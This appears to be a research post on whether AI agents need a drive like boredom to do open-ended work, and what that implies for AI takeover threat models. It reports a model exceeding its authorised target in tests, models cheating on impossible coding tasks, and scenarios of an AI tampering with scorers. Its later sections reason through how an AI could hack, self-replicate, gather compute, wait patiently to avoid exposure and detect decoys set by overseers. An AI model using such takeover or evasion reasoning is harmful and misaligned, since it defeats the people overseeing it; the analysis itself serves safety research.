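An agent can now do poorly without getting stuck in a loop. Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in a test of running a vending machine for a year, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. It recognised that it was being tested and treated bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers as traps. It also bargained weakly and placed only small orders, so it never got wholesale prices. A drive to seek novelty might not have made it less suspicious.

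Results from real businesses are too recent to show much. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three leading models started 15 companies at the end of November 2026 in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. All 15 lost money in their first 77 hours, but many new human businesses would do no better in three days.

Newer agents may stall less because they judge their own progress better, because developers have trained them to explore, or because their harnesses have improved. Or training may have given them an unintended drive to seek novelty. In that case, Taylor could still be right that an AI needs such a drive, but the claim would offer little reassurance because these agents would already have one.

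## Have AI systems done long, open-ended work without such drives?

If even one AI system completed an open-ended project without a drive to seek novelty, that would refute the claim that such a drive is necessary. By the end of 2026, AI systems had succeeded at several kinds of at least partly open-ended work, including playing unfamiliar games, solving old mathematical problems and designing new algorithms.

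### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small video games designed to test how well an agent copes with a world it has never seen (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. No instructions explain what the shapes are, what the keys do or what counts as winning.

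Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough that a player sometimes wins it by accident. To make sure that luck would not be enough to win the later levels, the designers had a program act at random for a million steps and required that it beat none of them. The bursts of random actions that Go-Explore used to get through Montezuma's Revenge would be of little use on those levels.

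People can solve every game. A player's score depends on how many levels it completes, with later levels counting for more. The score falls if the player needs more actions than the median person who completed the same level. A score of 100 per cent is therefore well above ordinary performance. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

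Frontier models scored under 1 per cent in March 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on an adapted one.

The designers expected a player to need something like a drive, writing that an agent must decide what to aim for based on its "own intrinsic drive and environmental cues". But the games provide one strong cue, because the agent can see which level it is on. A language model trained on a great deal of text about video games can infer that the aim is to reach the next level, and can then explore each level as a means to that end.

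### What the adapted setup added

If the adapted setup started many attempts and stopped those that made no progress, GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score would be weak evidence about the model itself.

The adapted setup mainly gives the model a better memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers the model's predecessor, lists two additions. The setup keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and it summarises the older parts of a long conversation (compaction). On the standard setup, the model has to rely on the notes it chooses to carry forward.

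OpenAI had argued for these two settings in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the games. The company found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. With both settings on, the model's score on the public games almost tripled, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

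| Model | Standard setup | With reasoning kept and old history summarised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July, public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for Gemini come from Faisal, who describes its second setup only as a provider adapter, so the details may differ from OpenAI's.

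Neither of OpenAI's settings suggests moves, rewards unusual ones or alerts the model when it is stuck. The model still did the exploring, with a harness that helped it remember what it had found. Memory also made up for limited reasoning. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. On the adapted setup, it never scored below 96.7 per cent, even with reasoning set to "none".

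The Decoder reports that ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison between models fair. That is a good reason to publish the standard scores, but scores obtained with those settings are more informative about drives. A person who can't remember which corridors they have searched will go in circles however bored they get, so an agent should have a working memory before anyone blames its failures on a missing drive.

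Other harnesses give the model more help. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 per cent on the public games this way. That score is slightly inflated, because the researchers replayed any game with a score below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system AVO raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 per cent.

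Boredom is supposed to make an agent give up a plan that isn't working. In the harness of Zeng and colleagues, a failed prediction does this without the agent having to be bored. If the program predicts that a key will move the blue square and the square stays where it is, the model has to revise the rules and discard any plan based on the old ones.

GPT-6 Astra built checks like this for itself when it could run code. In one maze-like game, it first wrote a program to find its way around, then one to fight guards and another to predict how patrols would move. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what it observed. ARC Prize cautions that these results reflect the model together with its tools, which the human testers did not have.

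### How the model explored

GPT-6 Astra explored efficiently. On the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. GPT-6.2 Astra used 64 per cent fewer actions than people on the 25 public games, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (凤凰网, 2026). OpenAI notes that models aren't told how the games are scored, so they had no explicit reason to limit their actions.

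ARC Prize observed that once frontier models understand how a game works, they generally complete it about as efficiently as people do. An agent that explores only to reach a goal should behave this way. In contrast, Burda and colleagues' curious Atari agent kept jumping over a skull after it had collected all the points it knew how to get. But the comparison doesn't rule out curiosity in the frontier models. A curious person who also wants to win may put off exploring until after winning, and because the games end at that point, they can't show whether the models would do the same.

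As ARC Prize points out, the games also have fixed rules and goals and lack the open-endedness of the real world. The designers intended each game to take a person about 20 minutes. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, called the result impressive but expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The organisers are now preparing ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal describes as a test of inventing new ideas.

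### Longer projects

Mathematical research is open-ended in a way the games are not, because nobody can list in advance the intermediate results a proof will need. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem from the 1970s about networks that stay connected when any single link is removed. The conjecture is that every such network has a collection of loops such that each link lies on exactly two of them. Faisal reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

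Mathematicians had spent decades on the obvious approaches to both problems, so solving them almost certainly required abandoning some approaches. A finished proof does not show who or what abandoned them. It could have been the model while reasoning, a harness that ran many attempts in parallel, or, for the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge.

According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team thinks 2026 showed that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. If so, these projects had an exact goal and a reliable way to check whether an argument was correct. A system with those advantages can tolerate a great many failures and detect each one without getting bored. The proofs are therefore good evidence that a model, its harness and sometimes a human partner can together do very long and unpredictable work, but weaker evidence of what the model would do alone on a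 project with no clear test of success.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers estimated this length at about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that the figure for leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By February 2026, their estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than ten hours, with a very wide margin of error because they had few tasks that long.

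An agent that reliably got stuck after an hour could not achieve this. But a long task is not necessarily open-ended. Reconciling a year of invoices takes days but involves few surprises, and METR's tasks generally have clear instructions and automatic scoring.

Frontier agents can still stall. 凤凰网 describes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra ran for seven days without making any progress. The tester, Theo Browne, has a project in which AI models rewrite the programming language TypeScript in another language, Rust. The same model had just explored the ARC-AGI-3 games with far fewer actions than people need, so a general inability to explore probably doesn't explain the stall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that the model solves extremely hard problems but is bad at working out what the user wanted, a weakness that a curious agent could also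 have.

Agents that can't make progress sometimes go outside the task they were given. OpenAI tested whether models would exceed their instructions when a task was difficult or impossible. It reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The older model, at least, could abandon an approach that wasn't working.

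### Variety in the harness

Some systems combine a language model with an evolutionary search, so that the harness preserves alternatives even if the model tends to repeat itself. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves computer programs in this way:

1. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score it automatically.
2. The harness picks an earlier program from an archive, along with a few others for inspiration.
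3. A language model proposes changes to it.
4. The harness runs and scores the new version, stores promising results, and goes back to the second step.

AlphaEvolve's archive is based partly on MAP-Elites and partly on methods that let several populations develop separately. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, from 1969, needed 49.

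Its developers tested it without evolution by giving the model the same starting program every time, and the results were clearly worse on both problems they tried. This shows that building on earlier results helps, but not whether variety itself helps, because the change removed the good earlier programs as well as the unusual ones.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues described in 2025, applies a similar search to an agent's own code. The agent edits its code, the harness tests the new version on programming tasks, and every version that still works goes into an archive. The harness favours versions with high scores and versions with few descendants when choosing which to modify next. Over 80 rounds, the success rate on a set of real software problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Some of the best agent's ancestors did worse than the versions they were modified from.

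Without the archive, when each round could modify only the newest version, the success rate reached only about 23 per cent. This large difference has a simple explanation that doesn't involve novelty. Each version has to write the next one, so an edit that makes the agent a worse programmer also harms every later edit. An archive lets the search return to a version from before the mistake. The search also mildly favours versions with few descendants, but that preference is built into the harness rather than the agent that edits the code.

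*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds variety into both its models and the tasks they practise on. The system starts with at least three related language models and repeatedly merges them to produce new ones. A larger model generates tasks, and a judge model rejects those too similar to earlier ones. The system records which tasks each model can solve. It keeps the best model, then favours models whose solved tasks differ most from those of better performers.

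The researchers measured the share of test questions that at least one model in a group could answer. By this measure, a group of eight evolved 7-billion-parameter models beat a single 72-billion-parameter model by nearly 10 per cent. But the group had eight attempts at each question, while the large model had one. When the researchers gave one ordinary small model eight attempts at the same questions, the evolved group beat it by only 0.6 per cent, and the lead averaged 2 per cent across four families of models. Most of the advantage over the large model therefore seems to come from having more attempts, with deliberate variety adding a little.

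All three systems run long searches for something new without asking the model to prefer novelty. They still depend on the model for ideas, and a drive could be hidden in how it comes up with them.

### Did the models pick up human drives?

The models may have picked up drives like boredom or curiosity from the human writing they were trained on. For example, to continue a scientist's notebook convincingly, a model has to predict when the scientist will drop a failing experiment.

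One way to look for such a drive is to leave a model without a task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), Stefan Szeider gave six frontier models a memory but no task, and ran them in a loop that kept prompting them to continue. Across 18 runs, some agents took on projects that lasted many rounds, some experimented on their own thinking, and others theorised about their own nature. Several models did the same kind of thing in every run.

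The agents did not behave like KD, the patient who sat at home after his strokes. But the loop prompted them for another response every time, so they could not sit idle. People write a lot about what an AI would do with its freedom, and a model may reproduce those stories when someone gives it a similar scenario.

Conversations between copies of a model, however, suggest that an AI without something like boredom can get stuck on one subject when it has no set task. In its system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), Anthropic describes letting two copies talk without a set topic. They nearly always turned to the nature of consciousness, and many went on to exchange thanks and spiritual reflections until they were sending each other little more than symbols or silence.

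Researchers can also study a model's internal activity. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), an Anthropic team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. They recorded the model's internal activity and extracted a typical pattern for each emotion. They then checked when these patterns appeared during other work and what happened when the team strengthened or weakened them.

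In one test, the model had to write code for requirements it could not meet honestly. The pattern for desperation grew stronger as its attempts failed, and peaked when the model considered cheating. Strengthening this pattern made the model cheat more often, and strengthening the pattern for calm made it cheat less.

This is close to the alarm and push in Elpidorou's account of boredom. The experiment is better evidence than a model's own description of its feelings, because changing the signal changed the behaviour. But the signal stood for desperation rather than boredom, and it made the model more willing to cheat, which is not the same as exploring better. The experiment also doesn't show that the model finds the state unpleasant in itself. A pattern could represent "this isn't working" and influence the next step much as a note in a log would.

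### Which claim does success refute?

The successes most clearly suggest that developers don't need to build in a drive on purpose. The harnesses around these models have no boredom mechanism, and small models learned to find new solutions when Szot and colleagues rewarded them only for success. The evidence from the strongest systems is less certain because companies don't publish all the rewards they use in training. OpenAI could have rewarded GPT-6.2 Astra for exploring, as Ye and colleagues did with their small models.

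The successes are less clear evidence that an AI needs no drive at all, because someone who thinks it needs one can see each success as a sign that the model absorbed a drive from human text.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 make that explanation less convincing. GPT-5.5 also learned from human text, but it scored 0.4 per cent, according to OpenAI. If human text supplies the drive, GPT-5.5 should have had it too, so the drive wasn't enough and something else must explain why later models did so well. Memory is part of the explanation, since GPT-5.6 Sol's score almost tripled without any change to the model. The rest could be better reasoning or more practice at exploring, though the scores alone can't rule out a drive that later training strengthened.

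Researchers could test this more directly with the Anthropic team's methods. They could find the patterns for boredom, frustration and curiosity in a model that plays these games well, suppress them, and see whether the model still abandons theories that have stopped working. If it did, it would be hard to argue that those drives are necessary. If it got stuck while its reasoning and memory stayed intact, there would be much better evidence than there is now that a drive is necessary.

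## Which takeover-relevant tasks require open-ended exploration?

An AI that stalls on some open-ended projects could still take over if the takeover did not depend on them. Published scenarios are fairly consistent about what an AI would need to take over.

In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, the AI safety researcher Clymer imagines U3, an AI that speeds up its own company's research while hiding its aims, then seizes control of the company's computers. It copies itself into data centres in several countries, earns money from remote jobs, trading and scams, and spends the money on more computing power. Clymer calls the story a plausible nightmare, not a prediction. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, quotes the ending of the AI 2027 scenario, in which an AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before killing nearly everyone. Amodei, who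 runs the AI company Anthropic, expects in *The Adolescence of Technology* that a powerful AI could control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

TakeOverBench, a website that tracks test results, lists eight dangerous abilities and four takeover scenarios that draw on them. Three of the scenarios require long-horizon planning. The fourth, in which an AI takes over by improving itself, requires only the ability to develop AI.

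Researchers have tested models on some of these tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has models attack simulated networks, most recently in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) measures how often models can install working copies of themselves on other machines. For AI research, Fortune (2026) reports Anthropic's figures for how much of the company's code its models write.

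Tasks differ in how much exploration they require and how much harm stalling does. If progress can be measured reliably, a simple rule can detect that an agent is stuck. If people have already written down the steps, the agent doesn't have to discover them. If stalling does little harm, another attempt can replace the one that got stuck. Nobody has measured most of this directly, so the answers in the table are judgements based on the sources beside them.

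| Task | Does progress give a reliable signal? | Can an AI copy the steps from people? | What would stalling cost? | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computer systems | Usually, because access either works or fails, but defenders can set up decoys | Largely, though a well-defended network may require new methods | Little while nobody is watching, but a lot once defenders are looking for an intruder | AISI, Clymer |
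| Gaining money and computing power | Yes, because an agent can check its balance and count its machines | Yes, because people have described countless ways of earning money | Little, because other copies can go on earning | Clymer |
| Running copies of itself | Yes, because a new copy either responds or doesn't | Mostly, because setting up a model on a server is routine work | Little at first, but delays give people time to find and remove copies | Air and colleagues |
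| Persuasion and alliances | Often not, because people can hide their doubts or pretend to agree | Partly, because general advice is plentiful but every ally is different | A lot, if an ally becomes suspicious and reports the AI | Clymer, TakeOverBench |
| AI research | Yes for experiments with a score, but much less for the choice of what to study | Partly, because published methods are available but new discoveries are not | Little while a company pays for the research and wants it to succeed | Clymer, Fortune |
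| Running industry without people | Yes for output, but a new plant may take years to produce any | Partly, because much industrial skill is unwritten and nobody has done this without workers | A lot, if the AI has already lost human help | Vitalik Buterin, Amodei |

Exploration matters most for alliances, for choosing research directions and for running industry. Most of the test results concern the other tasks.

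### A network with no planted way in

AISI's hardest *cyber range*, a simulated network for testing attacks, is Zero Energy. It represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. AISI had put a weak path into its earlier ranges for models to find, but it didn't put one into Zero Energy, so nobody could have listed the steps of a successful attack in advance. AISI told each model to gain administrative control of the company's research systems and gave it no further guidance.

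*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). Twelve runs is a small sample, and a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would still succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty. Even 78 per cent would be a high success rate for an attack on a hardened network.

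The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. An agent that works like this has a reason to drop an idea when an experiment contradicts it, whether or not it is bored with it. The result is therefore strong evidence that current models can do at least one kind of open-ended intrusion without stalling. As with the mathematical proofs, it doesn't rule out that the models absorbed a drive from human text.

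The test was easier than a real attack. Software protected the individual machines, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the intrusion. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse and one standard Windows protection, and the machines lacked recent security updates. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The goal was narrow, and nobody tried to mislead the models about their progress or shut them out after a mistake.

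### Copies, money and computing power

Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade told each agent to break into a server and then install a working language model and harness on it. The success rate, which excludes runs in which the model refused, rose steeply from one generation of models to the next.

| Model | Released | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
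| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

These models installed an open model, Qwen3.5, rather than copies of themselves, because their developers keep their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on their own servers. In another experiment, the smaller open model Qwen3.6-27B copied itself. It spread from one machine in Canada to machines in the United States, then Finland, then India, and each new copy carried out the next attack. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human stepped in after the first instruction. Every target had a single easy weakness and no further defences.

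Air and colleagues could divide the task into eight milestones in advance, so it is not very open-ended. The failures also don't seem to come from a lack of boredom. Agents running the larger Qwen3.5 gained full control of the target in 64 per cent of runs, but then had to hand over the copying to a second agent, which found the model's files in only 26 per cent. Better instructions for the second agent would probably help more than a drive to seek novelty.

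*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes Anthropic's experiments with cheaper hardware. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the separate steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) reports that a stronger open model, GLM-5.2, spread copies of a model to all eight machines of a test network in four of five trials. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the experiments involved no hacking and no self-replication. The machines did have an entrance that required no login, and GLM-5.2 itself ran on a separate server throughout. The trials therefore show that a model can carry out the whole copying sequence when access is unrestricted, but not that it can survive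 on other people's devices.

There is less evidence about acquiring money and computing power. AISI's RepliBench tests skills such as passing identity checks and acquiring computing power, but the newest model with a RepliBench score on TakeOverBench is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, which scored 68 per cent. AISI cautions that a model might pass every part of the test and still be unable to replicate itself from start to finish.

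Clymer's U3 acquires the equivalent of 10,000 advanced AI chips within a few months. Real AI agents have done much worse at running vending machines and companies, but an AI would not need to invent a new kind of business. If it took remote jobs, its employers would set the tasks and complain about bad work, which would alert it to many of its failures.

### Research that people want to succeed

Fortune reports that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic adds to its own software, and that the company's engineers now ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic expects AI systems will soon be able to design, build and train their successors without human involvement. Fortune's figures measure code, which may grow much faster than the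 number of discoveries.

Much of AI research gives quick and fairly clear feedback. A researcher can change how a model learns, train a small version and compare the scores. An agent can repeat this thousands of times, and a harness like AlphaEvolve's can keep the variants that work. But the scores aren't always trustworthy. In Clymer's story, early models produce impressive but fake graphs and tamper with the machines that calculate their scores. An AI that directed copies of itself would have to guard against the same behaviour in them.

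Choosing what to study is more open-ended. At first, U3 can run experiments but is poor at choosing between ideas, so people set the direction. Its developers then train it to predict the results of every published machine learning experiment. An agent that can make such predictions can distinguish experiments with obvious answers from those that would teach it something. It would then have a learned estimate of the value of information without needing to enjoy discovery. The training would work less well for ideas that differ greatly from published work.

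Stalling is also less of a problem for an AI that does this work inside a company. The people around it want better AI too, so they would notice a lack of progress and suggest trying something else. As long as the AI depended on these colleagues, their boredom could substitute for boredom in the AI.

### Allies and factories

What persuasion requires depends on the target. A scammer who writes to a million people can test many messages, count the replies and keep whatever works. An AI that needs the trust of one particular security chief may get only one chance, and may wait months to learn whether a friendly conversation had any effect. In Clymer's scenario, U3 faces this problem when it wants intelligence agencies to rely on it, and it waits and builds trust. Psychology and history offer plenty of advice on how to win allies, but no method that works on everyone.

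Running industry without people is the least tested of these tasks and would require the most exploration. TakeOverBench's list of eight abilities does not include running an economy. An AI could read manuals for mines, power stations and chip factories, but engineers and technicians keep these running partly through skills that nobody has written down. When unexpected faults occurred, the AI would have to find new solutions. Each attempt would take longer than in the other tasks because physical systems are slow to respond, which would limit how many it could make in a year.

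The AI might not have to solve this problem before gaining control. In the ending that Buterin quotes, the AI builds its factories around people for about three months before it kills them. As long as people kept maintaining the power supply, a stalled robotics project would only delay the AI's plans.

### Work that suits an agent without boredom

Intrusion involves a lot of monotonous work, during which people's attention lapses. An agent that doesn't tire of searching for one wrong setting among ten thousand can check the last as carefully as the first. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, AISI found that performance kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and expected further improvement beyond that. This is consistent with persistence being useful, although extra tokens also let a model think longer and try new ideas.

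Waiting can be just as monotonous. U3's "first move is to be patient", because its developers are making it more capable every month and would shut it down if they discovered its aims. Suppose an AI has to wait two years for a good opportunity, and a taste for novelty gives it a 0.1 per cent chance each day of trying something that exposes it. It would have a 52 per cent chance of exposing itself before the two years are over. An AI without that taste for novelty would not face this risk.

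An AI could also run many copies of itself. Amodei expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working together with the others or independently at 10 to 100 times human speed. If each copy tries a different approach, no single copy has to change course.

For example, suppose there are 20 ways to attack a problem and only one works. An agent that picks one at random and never switches has a 5 per cent chance of success. Twenty copies of that agent are certain to succeed if someone assigns each a different approach. If each copy picks at random, some approaches get several copies and others none, and the chance of success is 64 per cent. If all the copies pick the same one, the chance falls back to 5 per cent.

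Copies of one model would probably favour the same approaches, much as Szot and colleagues' small models kept tapping the same button on a phone. The group therefore still needs a way to spread its efforts, but a numbered list of approaches and a rule that each copy takes the next one would be enough. This works only if the right approach is on the list and the copies can carry it out. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, so a few more copies would probably not have changed the result.

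### Opponents who adapt

Extra copies are less useful when a single failure can alert the defenders. If each of the 20 copies has a 5 per cent chance of raising the alarm, the chance that at least one raises it is 64 per cent. Once alerted, the defenders may block approaches that would have worked, including the one that was about to succeed. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview did not penalise the model for setting off security alerts, so they rewarded trying everything more than a real conflict would.

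One result suggests that AI models' ability against opponents may lag behind their technical skill. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 per cent success both in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting weaknesses, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94 and 85 per cent. The two models were almost level in evading detection, at 52 and 51 per cent. GPT-6 Astra also failed against fully hardened targets.

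Opponents can also make failure look like progress. In Lehman and Stanley's maze, dead ends near the exit misled the search even though no opponent was reacting to it. Defenders can build such dead ends on purpose and change them once an attacker notices them. U3's developers stage fake opportunities to rebel and check whether the model reports them. To an AI with hidden aims, a staged opportunity would look like a real chance to act on them.

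An argument like Taylor's has the most force here. In a conflict, a single agent may have to notice early, from ambiguous evidence, that its approach has stopped working, and no harness could run the attempt again. But boredom would be a poor guide, because a well-made decoy could keep supplying an intruder with new and interesting documents, and an agent that left only when it got bored would stay. To detect the decoy, the agent would have to check whether the documents fit what it knew about the company.

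Opponents can also learn to anticipate an agent that always chooses whatever looks best. The agent would then need to vary its behaviour, but it could do so deliberately, as a footballer aims penalties at different corners so that the goalkeeper can't predict the shot.

Existing tests include little opposition that adapts to what the AI does. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes one in which an automated process periodically scales down an agent's services to reclaim resources. That is much easier to deal with than people who study each response and change their plans. Buterin argues that technologies already under development could make a clean victory for an AI much harder, so the defences it faced could also improve during the conflict.

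No benchmark measures how well an AI pursues a strategy against people for years. For long-horizon planning, TakeOverBench uses METR's estimates of how long a task models can complete, and AISI calls benchmarks of this kind inexact predictors of performance. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* says that benchmarks usually test specific tasks or sequences of tasks, but evaluators need to know how success would change a credible path to harm. The newer vending machine test simulates a year and includes dishonest suppliers, but they only try to get the agent's money.

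A two-year campaign would last more than a thousand times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy. During that campaign, an AI could stick with an alliance that had stopped helping it in the third month, and none of these tests would have revealed the weakness. Faster thinking would not much shorten a test that could reveal it, because elections, court cases and construction projects would still take months or years.

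## What follows for threat models built on goal-directed AI?

A threat model describes, step by step, how harm could come about. The argument from boredom matters to a threat model only if it makes one of the steps less likely. Two influential models of AI takeover, one from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and one from Yudkowsky and Soares, show which steps the argument could affect.

### The premises

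Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the argument into six premises about the years before 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
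4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means this model is good enough to predict what the system could do with more power over people.

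Each premise assumes the ones before it, so the probability of the whole argument is the product of their six probabilities. Carlsmith put it at about 5 per cent in 2021 and at more than 10 per cent a year later. If a tendency to stall halved the probability of the fifth premise and did not change the others, it would halve the overall probability.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is shorter and its conclusion is more confident. Carlsmith summarises it in a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*:

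1. AIs that developers build with anything like current methods will have a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn rewards in training.
2. What such an AI wants most is a world that is almost worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligent AI of this kind could take over the world and get what it wants.
4. So if anyone builds a superintelligence with such methods, it will take over and create a world that is almost worthless to people.

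*The Problem*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute MIRI, argues that to complete long, complex projects in a world full of surprises, an AI needs both general skill at foreseeing and getting around obstacles and a disposition to keep pursuing its objectives without getting distracted or losing motivation.

### Which premises would change

If open-ended work only requires a way to redirect effort, neither argument needs to change, because agentic planning already provides one. Carlsmith's standard example is a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco. If the airline cancels the flight, the traveller books another or takes a train, and needs no motive beyond wanting to get there.

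Carlsmith also warns against assuming that an AI will need some ability because humans use it for the same task. He thinks such claims have a poor record. For example, the self-driving cars of 2021 had little broad understanding of what was going on, though people might have expected driving to require it.

If open-ended work requires a drive, Carlsmith's first premise is somewhat harder to satisfy, because developers have to create the drive as well as the planning. But under his second premise, developers have a reason to create it. He compares this to a world where people want tables and the only material for making them is flammable wood. Carpenters there have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if nobody wants the tables to be flammable.

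Adding a drive is also fairly easy. Burda and colleagues did it with two extra neural networks and a formula. An AI good enough at open-ended work to be dangerous would therefore have the drive, and developers would not have finished improving an AI that lacked it. If a takeover does require such a drive, the danger might come later, but it would still exist.

The arguments are weaker if the drive has to take its human form. Yudkowsky and Soares say they often meet a hopeful version of this idea, in which an AI stuck in ruts could not be truly intelligent, so a superintelligence would have to value novelty, variety and creativity, and would therefore want a golden age for everyone. If that were right, developers would get human-like values just by making AI more competent. Carlsmith's third premise and Yudkowsky and Soares's second would then both be doubtful.

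This hope depends on two claims, that competence requires human-like curiosity and that this curiosity brings other human values with it. The success of agents and search methods that explore in ways very different from human curiosity counts against the first claim. The second could be false even if the first were true.

### Would other human values come with curiosity?

Curiosity about something does not imply concern for it. An entomologist may be fascinated by beetles and still kill them and pin them to a board. An AI with human-like curiosity about people might want to find out how a city's residents behave when their food runs out.

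In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the reverse case of a superintelligence with every human value except a preference for novelty. It would repeat the same "best" day for ever. They don't expect this to happen, because engineers who could instil all the other values could probably avoid the mistake. But in their example a preference for novelty is only one value among many, and an AI with that value alone could fill the world with endless variety and no people.

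Taylor offers a better reason to expect human values to occur together. These values helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so a small change that removes one of them tends to make a person less capable. For example, people with pain asymbolia feel pain but aren't bothered by it, which makes them worse at protecting themselves. Among minds very similar to ours, the more capable ones should therefore be more likely to have human values.

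Taylor cautions that minds far from the human design could be more capable than ours without sharing our values. The argument therefore favours enhancing humans, one of the approaches Taylor recommends, and is reassuring about an AI only if its mind is close to a human one. Even among humans, capability and shared values are only loosely connected, as Byrnes's example of high-functioning sociopaths shows.

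Language models may be close to the human design in one respect, because they learn from human writing. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that they get most of their ability by imitation, and that human-like desires come along with the human-like behaviour. He illustrates the first claim with invented figures for a model's chance of producing a difficult proof. An untrained model might have a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance, which pretraining might raise to 0.1 per cent and later training to 30 per cent. Pretraining would then account for 47 of the roughly 49 tenfold improvements.

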